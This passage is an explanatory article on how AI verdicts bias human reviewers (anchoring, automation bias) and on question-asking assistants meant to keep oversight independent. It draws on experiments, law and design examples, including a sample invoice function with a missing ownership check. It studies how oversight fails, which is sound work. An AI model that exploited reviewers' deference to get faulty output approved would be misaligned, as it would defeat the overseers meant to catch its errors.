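# Question-asking AI assistance and the independence of human overseers' judgment

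## What happens to a reviewer's judgment when an AI gives its verdict first?

Human oversight of AI means that a person, called an overseer or reviewer, judges whether an AI system's output is correct or acceptable before anyone relies on it. The reviewer may be a programmer reading AI-written code or an editor checking a factual claim. Reviewers often have help from a second AI, which commonly gives a verdict on the item, such as "this claim is false" or "this code is safe". Reviewers tend to move towards the AI's verdict even when it is wrong. Some researchers therefore study question-asking assistants, which give the reviewer questions to consider or investigate, either in place of a verdict or in addition to one. A reviewer who gets both has still seen the AI's conclusion, so an experiment on one arrangement is weak evidence about the other.

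Suppose a programmer reviews an AI-written function that lets customers fetch invoices by number. The function checks that the customer has logged in but not that the invoice belongs to them, so anyone with an account can read other people's invoices by trying numbers. The assistant's verdict is: "This code is safe. It requires a login and blocks malicious database commands." The programmer confirms that both reasons are true and approves the code.

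Or suppose an editor has to check the sentence "the drug halved deaths in the trial". The trial counted deaths and hospital admissions together, and the drug halved the combined total, mostly by keeping people out of hospital. The assistant gives the verdict "true" and links to the trial's abstract. The editor opens the abstract, finds "50%" and moves on. Both reviewers did some checking, but only of what the assistant had pointed them to.

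### Three biases and two kinds of misplaced reliance

Anchoring is the pull of a first number or answer on later judgment. It can happen without a machine and without any trust in the source. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, trace the idea to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number draws people's estimates towards it.

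Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that audit code with the help of other software, uses the usual division into errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. The editor who prints the sentence about the drug makes an error of commission. The programmer in the code example would make an error of omission if the assistant listed two minor faults in the function and offered no opinion on the rest, and the programmer fixed those two and approved the function with the hole still in it.

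Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. That belief can be a reviewer's own hunch, formed without AI. When an AI gives its verdict first, the reviewer can adopt that verdict and then look for evidence to support it, as when the editor opens the abstract looking for "50%" and stops after finding it.

Overreliance means following an AI when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Human factors researchers have long called these misuse and disuse of automation, and *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause disuse. Both terms describe errors on individual items, whatever the cause, while anchoring, automation bias and confirmation bias explain how such errors arise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively, and they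 warn against the common practice of substituting stated trust or agreement rates. Stated trust describes how a reviewer feels about a system, which may not match what the reviewer does. A high rate of agreement with the AI could come from a careful reviewer of a good system or a careless reviewer of any system. A good measure of reliance shows whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

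Automation bias and anchoring overlap in practice, and Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring on a machine's advice as one facet of automation bias. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. Warning reviewers that the assistant makes mistakes may lower their trust in it and so weaken automation bias. The warning might do much less about anchoring, because even a number with no authority can produce it.

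### Why the second check has to be independent

A second check adds safety only where its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI misses 10% of the faults in some code and a human reviewer working alone misses 25%. If the faults they miss are unrelated, 2.5% get past both. If the reviewer misses everything the AI missed, 10% get past, as many as with no reviewer. The reviewer's judgment is independent in this sense if its errors do not follow the AI's, though the reviewer may well agree with the AI most of the time.

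Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, builds a model of how a reviewer loses this independence. The setting is safety engineering, where a team lists the ways in which a machine, such as a robot that cares for old people, could hurt someone. In one arrangement the AI drafts the list and engineers review it. Siddique names four things that then go wrong:

- The AI's categories frame the engineers' thinking, so hazards outside them are harder to imagine.
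- Checking the AI's entries takes time from searching for missing ones, since checking has a clear end and searching does not.
- An engineer who thinks of a hazard that the AI did not list starts to doubt it.
- Managers who see a draft appear in minutes allow less time for the whole job.

The model multiplies what the engineers can find by a reduction factor for each effect. Three losses of 20% each would leave about half of their original ability. In the alternative arrangement, the engineers and the AI make their lists separately, and a lead analyst merges them afterwards. The engineers don't see the AI's list while working, so time pressure is the only effect that remains.

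This is a theory. Siddique estimates that engineers spend 60 to 70% of their effort verifying what the AI found, but did not measure it, and the multiplication is an assumption. The mechanism is still plausible, and unlike laziness, it explains how a conscientious engineer can work carefully through an AI's list and still miss what the list left out.

Adding reviewers does not fix the problem if they all see the same verdict. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) discusses this for data labelling, where an AI often suggests labels and people correct them. The errors left after correction are more systematic than those of people who label from scratch, which are more or less random. Agreement between labellers then overstates the quality of the labels, because the labellers may be agreeing with the same suggestion.

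### How overall accuracy can hide missed errors

A short formula shows what independence is worth:

accuracy = q·a + (1 − q)·b

Here q is the AI's accuracy, the share of items it gets right, and a is the reviewer's accuracy on those items. The error-catch rate, b, is the reviewer's accuracy on the items the AI gets wrong. When the reviewer can only accept or reject the AI's answer, 1 − b measures overreliance and 1 − a measures underreliance. When there are many possible answers, an item counts toward b only if the reviewer both rejects the AI's answer and finds the right one.

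The following example is invented. An AI is right on 90% of 1,000 accept-or-reject items, so it makes 100 errors.

| Reviewer | a | b | Right overall | AI errors caught, of 100 | Correct outputs rejected, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.75 | 0.75 | 75.0% | 75 | 225 |
| Anchored | 0.97 | 0.30 | 90.3% | 30 | 27 |
| Accepts everything | 1.00 | 0 | 90.0% | 0 | 0 |

The anchored reviewer is 15 points more accurate overall than the independent one, but only 0.3 points more accurate than a policy of accepting everything. The anchored reviewer also lets 70 of the AI's 100 errors through, while the independent reviewer lets through 25. Overall accuracy can therefore hide a failure of oversight, and it hides more as AI improves, because b affects only the items the AI gets wrong. If the AI were right 99% of the time, a reviewer whose error-catch rate fell from 0.75 to zero would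 lose 0.75 percentage points of overall accuracy.

The independent reviewer catches 45 more errors but also makes 198 more wrongful rejections, so that reviewer is the better one to employ only if a missed error does more than about 4.4 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. That is surely true of the hole in the invoice code, but probably not of labels on holiday photographs. An assistant should raise b without lowering a very much.

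A gap between a and b does not prove anchoring either. Some items are hard for both people and machines, and a reviewer who never saw the verdict would also do badly on them. To show that the verdict caused the errors, an experiment needs to compare reviewers who saw it with reviewers who didn't.

In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, accuracy and error-catching moved in opposite directions. The researchers asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. In fact, the researchers had written the figures themselves and put mistakes in some. Every worker saw the same ten tables, but only the last seven, four of which had a mistake, counted toward the scores. All the workers marked each figure as right or wrong, and half also had to type in the correct value for any figure they marked wrong.

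The extra work made people let more wrong figures through but reject fewer correct ones. The group with the extra work had higher raw accuracy, 68% against 66%. Statistical models that adjusted for the workers' age, attitudes and other traits showed no difference in accuracy but confirmed the drop in corrections. A manager who tracked only accuracy would have seen no harm in the rule. The AI in this experiment was wrong on more than half of the scored tables, so missed errors lowered the score far more than they would with a system that is usually right.

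Workers corrected 82% of garbled digits but just 31% of mistakes that they could spot only by understanding the rules for emissions accounting. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers changed little. People with a favourable view of AI missed more of its errors than sceptics did. Every worker saw an AI suggestion, so the experiment does not show how many of these errors people would have caught without one.

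### What recent experiments measured

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals, 25 of them pathologists, to do a task from their own job, estimating what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same 20 with an AI's estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images in each round. The AI was a working system that detected cells very accurately on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

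The experts' estimates were more accurate on average with the AI. Without a countdown, their average error was 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and 11.7 with the AI. With the countdown, it was 15.3 alone and 12.2 with the AI. But experts who switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold, the 25% tumour cells a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing, were more often wrong than right to do so. This happened in 67 of the 560 judgments with AI. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in the other 38.

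The study divides those 38 cases by all 560 judgments, including those where the AI was right, to get an "automation bias rate" of 7%. This rate therefore doesn't show what share of the AI's errors experts followed or caught. Some of the 38 cases may also reflect ordinary variation, because an expert's estimates differ when they look at the same image twice, and the study had no group that did both rounds without AI for comparison.

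Anchoring is easier to see in the estimates themselves. A common measure is the weight of advice, (F − I) / (A − I), where I is a person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate. Someone who starts at 20%, hears 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model based on the same idea to all the judgments. The AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate 0.55. The AI's weight was 0.48 with a countdown and 0.41 without one. There were 19 wrong switches in each condition, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. Because there were so few cases, the researchers reported this difference without testing it statistically.

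A weight of 0.44 is above the 30% or so that people typically move towards another person's advice, but below the rational amount, which work cited by Rosbach and colleagues puts near 50% when the adviser is well-meaning and independent. Part of the 0.44 may not be anchoring, since a second look at an image can bring an expert's estimate closer to the truth, which the AI's figure also tracks. More worryingly, the AI's figure still swayed experts when it was poor, though less strongly. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Experts who had felt sure of their unaided estimates also relied on it slightly less, while those who felt sure with the AI's help relied on it more.

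An AI's verdict can change whether a reviewer admits to not knowing, as well as the answer they give. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in all. Everyone was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could decline to answer any of them. Only some participants had access to an AI's answers. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of them wrong. Deferring to the AI therefore couldn't be justified as following a good adviser.

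In the second experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could ask for the AI's answer. Across all five experiments, when no money was at stake, participants declined 17% to 44% of the time without AI and 1% to 6% of the time with it. It made no difference whether people had to request the AI's answer or were shown it automatically.

The extra answers were mostly wrong. With no money at stake, participants without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and participants with AI answered 9.2% correctly. Since the AI was almost never right, q in the formula is close to zero and accuracy is roughly b, so these figures are nearly a direct comparison of the error-catch rate with and without a verdict. The AI group answered more questions but got fewer right, which means some people gave up correct answers they would have reached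 alone. They were also more confident, averaging 75.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 29.6 for participants without AI.

Financial incentives helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants earned ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. When they could choose whether to ask the AI, they asked it less often, and their accuracy with AI rose to between 14% and 17%, still well below that of people without it. They declined to answer at most 8% of the time, compared with 21% to 41% for people who had the same payments but no AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of the payments on people's willingness to decline, but the data did not support this prediction.

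The participants were answering trivia questions, not reviewing work as professionals, and the experiments provide no evidence about an AI that is usually right. With such an AI, fewer "I don't know" answers might be reasonable. The result matters for oversight because "I can't tell" is often the most useful thing a reviewer can report. It signals that an item needs a closer look and sends it to a specialist or back for more evidence.

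The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of evidence on general-purpose AI for policymakers, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that its size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. It cites research in which slow, deliberate thinking countered anchoring. Cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer, is based on this idea. The report also says that researchers have little access to data on how people use these systems outside experiments. Automation bias also seems to depend on who is judging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared the US military academy at West Point with the general public, found rates of 9.0% and 3.9% in its two samples.

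That comparison counted only errors of commission. The experiments with pathologists, film questions and emissions tables in effect did the same, since they all showed people a wrong answer and counted who accepted it. Errors of omission have received less attention in this recent work, although code reviewers may make them more often, because a list of flagged faults leaves most of the code without comment.

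### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (consolidated version of July 2026) is a rare legal provision that names automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily. It requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. Providers, the companies that supply the systems, must enable overseers to remain aware of this bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system. These requirements are not yet binding. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

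Requiring awareness of automation bias offers limited protection, because a pathologist can know all about the bias and still drift towards the number on the screen. The power to override helps only someone who has noticed an error. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act's focus on providers because that focus does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Evidence from Beck and colleagues supports this criticism. They found that one extra box to fill in changed how many errors people caught, and the organisation that runs a review process may add such a box long after the provider has delivered the system.

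Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border uses. This is the closest the article comes to requiring independent judgment. But both people start from the match the system proposed, so they may make the same mistake.

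Article 14 sets no minimum error-catch rate, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle such a requirement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions one practical option, "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks its own staff for overreliance. If a drill plants known errors in reviewers' ordinary work and counts how many they catch, it measures b directly.

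## What does a question-asking assistant do?

A question-asking assistant takes in the item under review, often with another AI's verdict on it, and asks the reviewer one or more questions about the item and their reasons for judging it one way or the other. This differs from a chatbot that asks users to clarify what they want. Designers hope that giving reviewers something to find out will help them catch more AI errors, as measured by a reliance drill.

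### From Socrates to the reflection machine

The usual precedent for a question-asking assistant is Socrates, the Athenian philosopher of the fifth century BC. In Plato's dialogues, he questions people about justice or courage until a hidden assumption or contradiction becomes clear. In *The Maieutic Machine*, the AI researcher Francesca Rossi describes two sides of his method. Elenchus means examining a claim for inconsistencies, and maieutics, from the Greek for midwifery, means helping another person's ideas emerge through their own reasoning. Elenchus is closer to a reviewer's job, because a reviewer starts with someone else's claim.

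Teachers later turned Socratic questioning into a classroom technique with lists of question types. *Resurrecting Socrates in the Age of AI* (2025), a plan for a study of a tutoring chatbot, reproduces a list that Richard Paul published in 1990. Its six categories cover clarification, assumptions, reasons and evidence, viewpoints, consequences, and the question itself.

In medicine the idea became the "reflection machine", an addition to decision-support systems that recommend a diagnosis or treatment. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands built a small prototype in 2022 for multiple-choice cases in medicine and law. The user read a case, saw the system's suggestion and chose an answer. The machine then looked for a detail that did not fit the chosen answer well and asked whether the user had considered it.

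*Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to chronic low back pain. It describes a decision-support system as thinking "for" the doctor and a reflection machine as thinking "against" the doctor. In its example, a man of 40 has had back pain for over a year. The pain spreads to his legs when he walks, eases when he rests, and makes him lean forward. The system estimates his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28%, so the surgeon sends him to a programme of physical and psychological treatment, which does not cure the pain. A physiotherapist there happens to think of spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. A scan confirms it, and three months after an operation he has no symptoms.

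A reflection machine would be designed to do what the physiotherapist did by luck. Haselager and colleagues propose that it ask about the weakest evidence for the doctor's decision, the strongest evidence for the alternative, and missing evidence, such as a test nobody has ordered, that could have changed the recommendation.

*AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (Sarkar, 2024) proposes question-asking AI for a much wider public. Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, wants AI to act as a "provocateur" that criticises people's work and questions their assumptions instead of finishing the work for them. He describes a history professor who asked a chatbot how to evaluate Thomas Jefferson's legacy and got a summary of "the general consensus". Historians learn to ask who constructed an account, why, and from what sources, and Sarkar suggests that the chatbot could have supplied such questions with its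 answer. He also cites a 1988 study in which Gavriel Salomon found that students' reading comprehension improved lastingly when software periodically asked them critical questions.

Sarkar is mainly concerned with judgments that nobody can mark right or wrong. But code and factual claims usually have right answers, so an experiment can count the errors that questions help people catch.

### Five kinds of question

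Suppose the editor from the earlier example is checking the sentence "the drug halved deaths in the trial", and the assistant offers questions. They could be of several kinds:

- What to look up: "How many people died in each group?"
- Which assumption the conclusion needs: "What does the 50% in the abstract have to measure for the sentence to be true?"
- What would change the answer: "What result in the trial report would make you reject the sentence?"
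- What the reviewer thought beforehand: "Did you expect the sentence to be true before you opened the abstract, and why?"
- What speaks against the favoured option: "You are leaning towards accepting the sentence. Which figure in the report fits it worst?"

These questions require the assistant to know different things. It can suggest looking up the deaths only if it has some idea of where an error would show. Asking what the editor thought beforehand requires no knowledge of drugs or trials, and an interface could print that question beside every item. The question will never contain a factual mistake, but it won't lead the editor to the death counts either. To ask what counts against the favoured option, the assistant has to know which option that is, so it needs either a verdict or the editor's provisional answer.

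Generic questions are easy to produce, but some designers doubt their value. In *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, von Davier, Lee and colleagues (2026) discuss two systems they built, ArtBot for interpreting paintings and Privy for spotting privacy risks in planned AI products. Both base their questions on knowledge of the field. For instance, ArtBot might tell users that an artist worked during a revolution and ask whether that changes their interpretation. The researchers suspect that just asking "Why?" would have produced less reflection, but they call this speculation and did not test it.

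### Ten things to ask about a recommendation

In *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) tried to list systematically what such questions can be about. They started with a doctor who chooses a treatment with a system's recommendation on the screen.

The researchers grouped related entries from two existing lists into ten categories. One list comes from Paul's work on Socratic questioning and divides thinking into eight elements: purpose, the question at issue, information, inferences, concepts, assumptions, implications and point of view. The other is a bank of more than 50 questions that users commonly have about AI systems, such as why a system made a prediction or what would have changed it.

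The question bank pairs each user question with a technical explanation that would answer it. Fischer and colleagues used it in reverse, turning each explanation into a question for the user. For example, an explanation that ranks age as the most important factor becomes a question about whether age matters for this patient. They also recommend questions that require people to analyse, evaluate or create, which are the higher levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of learning goals.

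An appendix to *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* gives sample questions for medicine and teaching. Most of the examples below are adapted from the medical ones.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Case information | When did the patient have the earlier back operation, and on which part of the spine? |
| Relevance of data | Could this symptom come from some other condition? |
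| Dataset | Did the model learn from enough patients like this one? |
| Causal structure of the recommendation | Does the diagnosis really follow from the symptom? |
| Alternatives to the recommendation | What else would explain these findings? |
| Decision-maker's assumptions and expectations | What are you taking for granted? |
| Stakeholder preferences | Does the patient want to avoid a long stay in hospital? |
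| Consequences of the decision | What unintended effects could the treatment have? |
| Change intervention | Could the patient stop smoking first, to improve the odds of surgery? |
| Model behaviour | Would the recommendation differ for a patient five years older? |

The evidence that these are the right ten is thin. An orthopaedic surgeon and an orthopaedics researcher, who both already worked with the team, saw no obvious gaps. Three education researchers expected the list to suit teachers who use software to plan lessons and exercises. A participant in a later discussion said the sample questions were very close to the ones teachers already ask themselves, which could mean either that the list is realistic or that it would add little. Fischer and colleagues did not test whether any of the questions improve decisions.

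Some categories of question suit code review and fact-checking better than others. The editor could use a question about case information, such as "What did the trial count?", before seeing any verdict. Questions about the recommendation's causal structure, its alternatives or the model's behaviour make sense only once there is a recommendation. Much of the taxonomy therefore applies only to an assistant that adds questions to a verdict. Stakeholder preferences don't affect whether a sentence is true, but they matter when a programmer asks whether code does what its users need.

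### How a prediction becomes a question

*Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2026) applies the taxonomy to back pain. The prototype copies a tool clinicians already use, which predicts how likely each of three treatments is to succeed for a given patient, and adds five predefined questions. In one, the prototype points out that the patient, at 47, is close to the model's threshold of 50 and asks whether age is relevant in this case. In another, it asks how confident the clinician is.

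For the most elaborate question, the clinician picks a treatment and says whether its predicted success should go up or down. The software then recalculates the prediction for every possible combination of patient features and selects the smallest change that has the largest effect. For one patient, changing the answer on expected recovery from "no" to "yes" would raise the predicted success of surgery from 23.40% to 46.32%. The prototype therefore asks whether the clinician can change that expectation. The six spine specialists who saw the prototype had mixed opinions of its questions.

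Predefined questions fit only the tool for which someone wrote them. Fischer and colleagues therefore propose a more flexible method, in which a language model writes the question. It has four steps:

1. The decision-support system takes the patient's data and predicts which treatment is most likely to work. In their example the answer is conservative care, meaning treatment without surgery.
2. A method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) estimates how much each feature of the patient contributed to that prediction.
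3. Software inserts the prediction, the features for it and the features against it into a prompt for a language model. The prompt requests a concise question about why the decision-maker would choose this option despite the reasons against it.
4. The language model writes the question. Here it asks why the clinician would prioritise conservative care "despite concerns about recovery expectation, prior surgery, and neuromuscular conditions".

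LIME works by trial and error. It makes many altered copies of the patient's data, records the model's prediction for each copy, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to copies that closely resemble the real patient:

prediction ≈ w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x stands for a feature and might, for instance, be 1 if the copy keeps the patient's real value and 0 if it doesn't. Each w is the weight of that feature's contribution. If w for "prior surgery" is −0.10, the patient's surgical history lowers the model's score for conservative care by about ten percentage points. The formula holds only for cases similar to this patient's, and another patient would get different weights.

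A negative weight describes how the decision-support model behaves, which may not match the medical facts. The language model turns "this feature lowers the score" into a "concern" that the clinician must answer. If the decision-support model learned a false pattern, the question presents that pattern to the clinician as a reasonable doubt.

LIME can also weigh only what the model receives as input. This is a problem in the case of the patient with spinal stenosis, where the clue was that he leaned forward when he walked. If the tool's questionnaires don't record this, the method will not lead to a question about it. One of the medical experts who commented on the taxonomy raised the same difficulty about data missing from a dataset. A language model could fill the gap from its general medical knowledge, but a few of the generated questions mentioned measurements, such as haemoglobin levels,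 that the patient data did not contain. The team's own 2025 paper had advised against using language models for this job and recommended that designers write the questions with experts.

This method differs very little from one that generates explanations. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs at once, used SHAP, another method for estimating feature contributions, to find the three features that mattered most to each prediction. A GPT model then turned them into a short explanation. The main difference is whether the language model is prompted to write a question or an explanation. Both can contain the same information, so an experiment that compares them should keep that information constant. Otherwise it can't show whether a difference in results came from the question form or from the information.

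Code and factual claims don't come as a table of features. Fischer et al. (2026) list this as an open problem in *Supporting Reflection and Forward Looking Reasoning*, a poster about the same project. They ask how to get relevant questions from systems, such as medical chatbots, that may have no feature-by-feature explanation to draw on.

*Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes a system for helping people revise essays whose method needs no such explanation. The system first diagnoses an essay's weaknesses. Several question generators, each working from a different part of the diagnosis, then write candidate questions, and a separate call to a language model picks one. The first criterion is relevance to a diagnosed weakness, and the second is whether the writer can answer without outside research, followed by others including scope and clarity. A fact-checking assistant would have to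 drop the rule about outside research, because the most useful question about the drug requires the editor to consult the full trial report.

A system must find a weakness before it can ask about it, so its question follows from something close to a verdict. The interface determines how much of that verdict reaches the reviewer.

### Three design choices

Designers can show questions instead of a verdict or alongside one. Most proposals so far show both. Fischer and colleagues put a question below the predictions for the three treatments, and Sarkar imagines questions that come with the chatbot's answer. Microsoft's guidance page for designers, *AI-framed questioning*, also describes questions posed alongside AI outputs. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that gives people short prompts instead of a recommendation when they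 have to judge a text. Each prompt begins "Look for…" and names a feature to check. Although these prompts are phrased as instructions, they direct attention without giving a conclusion, as questions do.

If the assistant leaves out its verdict, the verdict can't influence the reviewer, but the reviewer also loses its help on the items the AI gets right. Reviewers might therefore catch a larger share of the AI's errors but judge the other items less accurately.

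Timing also matters. A question asked before the reviewer's first judgment affects what they look at, while one asked afterwards tests a conclusion they may want to defend. ArtBot and Privy make users write down their own thoughts before they get further help from the AI. The 2022 reflection machine asked its questions after the user had chosen an answer, but by then the user had also seen the system's suggestion, so even that first choice might have been anchored to it. One question in the back-pain prototype is whether the prediction changes the clinician's initial judgment. This question works properly only if the clinician formed a judgment before looking at the predictions, which are on the same screen.

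An experiment is cleanest if it records the reviewer's judgment before they see anything from the AI, and then shows them the question. The experimenter can then count how many wrong answers reviewers corrected after seeing the question and how many right answers they changed to wrong ones. But writing down a first answer is itself a form of cognitive forcing, so the experiment needs a comparison group that also commits to an answer but gets no question.

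The last choice is how much of the AI's verdict to reveal in a question. Microsoft illustrates its guidance with a screen from a study in which an AI assessed the logic of short arguments. The argument on the screen is that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity, because Britain ended up repealing a 2010 equality bill. The AI asks whether the failure of one bill means that other government actions would fail too. Almost anyone who read that would know what the AI thinks of the argument. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, a project that reframes information as questions, tested this kind of wording on 210 people. Privy's questions can be just as revealing. Von Davier and colleagues quote one that asks how a designer could encourage users to review their sharing settings regularly, which effectively recommends that the designer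 do so.

The invoice function from the earlier example shows the range. In simplified form, it might look like this:

```
def get_invoice(user, number):
    if not user.logged_in:
        return "Please log in"
    return invoices.find(number)
```

An assistant that has noticed the missing ownership check could raise it with the programmer in several ways:

| Form | Wording | What the programmer learns about the AI's view |
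|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "This code is unsafe. Any customer with an account can read other customers' invoices." | The conclusion and the reason |
| Leading question | "Shouldn't the function check that the invoice belongs to the customer who requests it?" | Nearly the same |
| Open question | "Who can get an invoice out of this function?" | That access is worth a look |

The leading question works almost as well as the verdict when the assistant is right, and can do almost as much damage when it is wrong. An assistant that thought the code safe might ask, "Since the function already requires a login, is there any reason to hold it back?" That assistant or one that thought the code unsafe could ask the open question, so the programmer can't tell from the wording which conclusion to expect.

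Researchers could measure how much a question's wording reveals by showing the question, without the code, to people who then guess the assistant's verdict. If they guess no better than chance, the wording reveals little. The choice of which code to ask about can also reveal the verdict. If an assistant asks only about code it classifies as suspect, every question is a warning, and a function with no question looks approved. This could lead to the same errors of omission as a list of flagged faults, unless the assistant also asks about code it classifies as sound.

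An open question also makes it easier for the programmer to make a mistake. If the assistant asks who can get an invoice from the function, the programmer may correctly answer "anyone who has logged in" and still approve the code.

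## Why might a question protect judgment better than a verdict or an explanation?

The programmer who answers an open question and still approves the faulty code has at least thought about who can get an invoice. Researchers have proposed four ways such thinking could protect a reviewer's judgment. The reviewer may reach a judgment before seeing the AI's, think of reasons against a conclusion, have to make an effort before accepting an answer, or find the answer easier to check. Most of the evidence comes from experiments without AI-written questions, so it helps establish whether each mechanism works but only indirectly whether a question would trigger it.

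### Judging first

If seeing an AI's answer influences a reviewer's judgment, an obvious remedy is for the reviewer to judge first. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An image classifier that the company was thinking of adopting flagged any finding it scored at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw the flags with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional reading before seeing the flags and could then revise it.

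The radiologists who judged first followed the AI somewhat less, marking 65% of the flagged findings as present, compared with 71% in the other group. The researchers separately examined findings on which they expected radiologists to agree, since the right answer is most certain there. When the AI was wrong about these, the radiologists who judged first were right 66% of the time and the others 62%. When the AI was right, those who judged first were right 94% of the time and the others 96%. With 19 people, a four-point difference could easily be chance. If both differences were real, judging first would still reduce the total number of correct readings, because this AI was right about 94% of all findings.

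After seeing the flags, the eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 readings, and revised only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. Their judgment stayed independent largely because they ignored the AI's advice, even when it was good. They rated the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group, and rated it much lower for speeding up their work, although both groups averaged just over three minutes an image.

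The order also mattered less for flagged findings that call for urgent care, where the two groups were almost level at 65% and 67%. The gap came from the less serious findings, at 65% and 76%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into the critical findings regardless of the order, though they chose this comparison only after seeing the results.

They also cite two earlier experiments with lay participants. One found marginal gains from judging first, and the other detected neither anchoring nor any difference in performance. Altogether, the evidence modestly supports the popular idea of judging first. It also suggests a problem for any assistant that responds after the reviewer has judged, because reviewers don't want to reopen a finished case. A question might work better than a bare flag because it gives the reviewer something to look into, but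 the radiologists were never asked one.

### Thinking of reasons against

*Considering the opposite a corrective strategy for social judgement* (Lord, Preston and Lepper, 1984) argues that several biases come from the same failure to consider possibilities at odds with one's current beliefs. Its two experiments examined how people take in new evidence on social issues and how they test an impression of someone's personality. Some participants were explicitly told to consider the opposite, while others got materials that made the opposite possibility stand out. Both approaches corrected the bias better than telling people to be fair and unbiased.

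Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, applied the idea to anchoring. In their account, someone asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks first tests whether it could cost 40,000, and so thinks of Mercedes and BMWs. Those examples are still fresh when the person estimates the price, and they pull the estimate upwards. Thinking of reasons against the number should bring the rest of what the person knows back to mind.

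To test this, an experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to garages and dealers and asked 60 car experts, all with more than five years in the trade, what it was worth. The car stood in front of them. He mentioned that he had thought of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. With half of the experts he added that a friend found this figure too high (or too low), and asked what argued against it. The average estimates, in marks, were:

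| Price the experimenter mentioned | No further question | Asked what argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap | 1,043 | 347 |

One question removed two-thirds of the gap. This is impressive because, in earlier research the paper cites, neither a prize for accuracy nor an explicit warning about the bias and its direction reduced anchoring, which is discouraging for a law that relies on overseers' awareness. However, the experiment had only 15 experts in each of its four groups, and the question was leading because it came with a friend's opinion that the price was wrong. Some experts may simply have given weight to the friend's opinion.

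In a second study, researchers asked 31 students how likely it was that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and that the opposition leader Oskar Lafontaine would become a candidate. The students first compared each probability with 20% or 80%, figures that the researchers described as random. Some then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it wouldn't, and some listed none. The estimates moved in the direction of the arguments, but the gap between estimates made after 20% and after 80% did not change significantly.

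This suggests that counter-arguments offset the anchor's influence without reducing it. In the garages, every expert gave reasons against the price just mentioned, so the two groups' estimates moved closer together. When the anchor is right, arguing against it leads away from the truth, and Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that considering the opposite can distort a previously accurate judgment. An assistant that asks for objections to every verdict could therefore help reviewers catch more errors but also make them reject more correct outputs.

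Asking for objections may do less damage when they are hard to find. The experts gave an average of 2.67 reasons against 5,000 marks but only 1.33 against 2,800, which was much closer to what they thought the car was worth. An editor who looks for reasons to doubt a true sentence may also find few, and could take that as evidence that the sentence is true.

### Forcing people to make an effort

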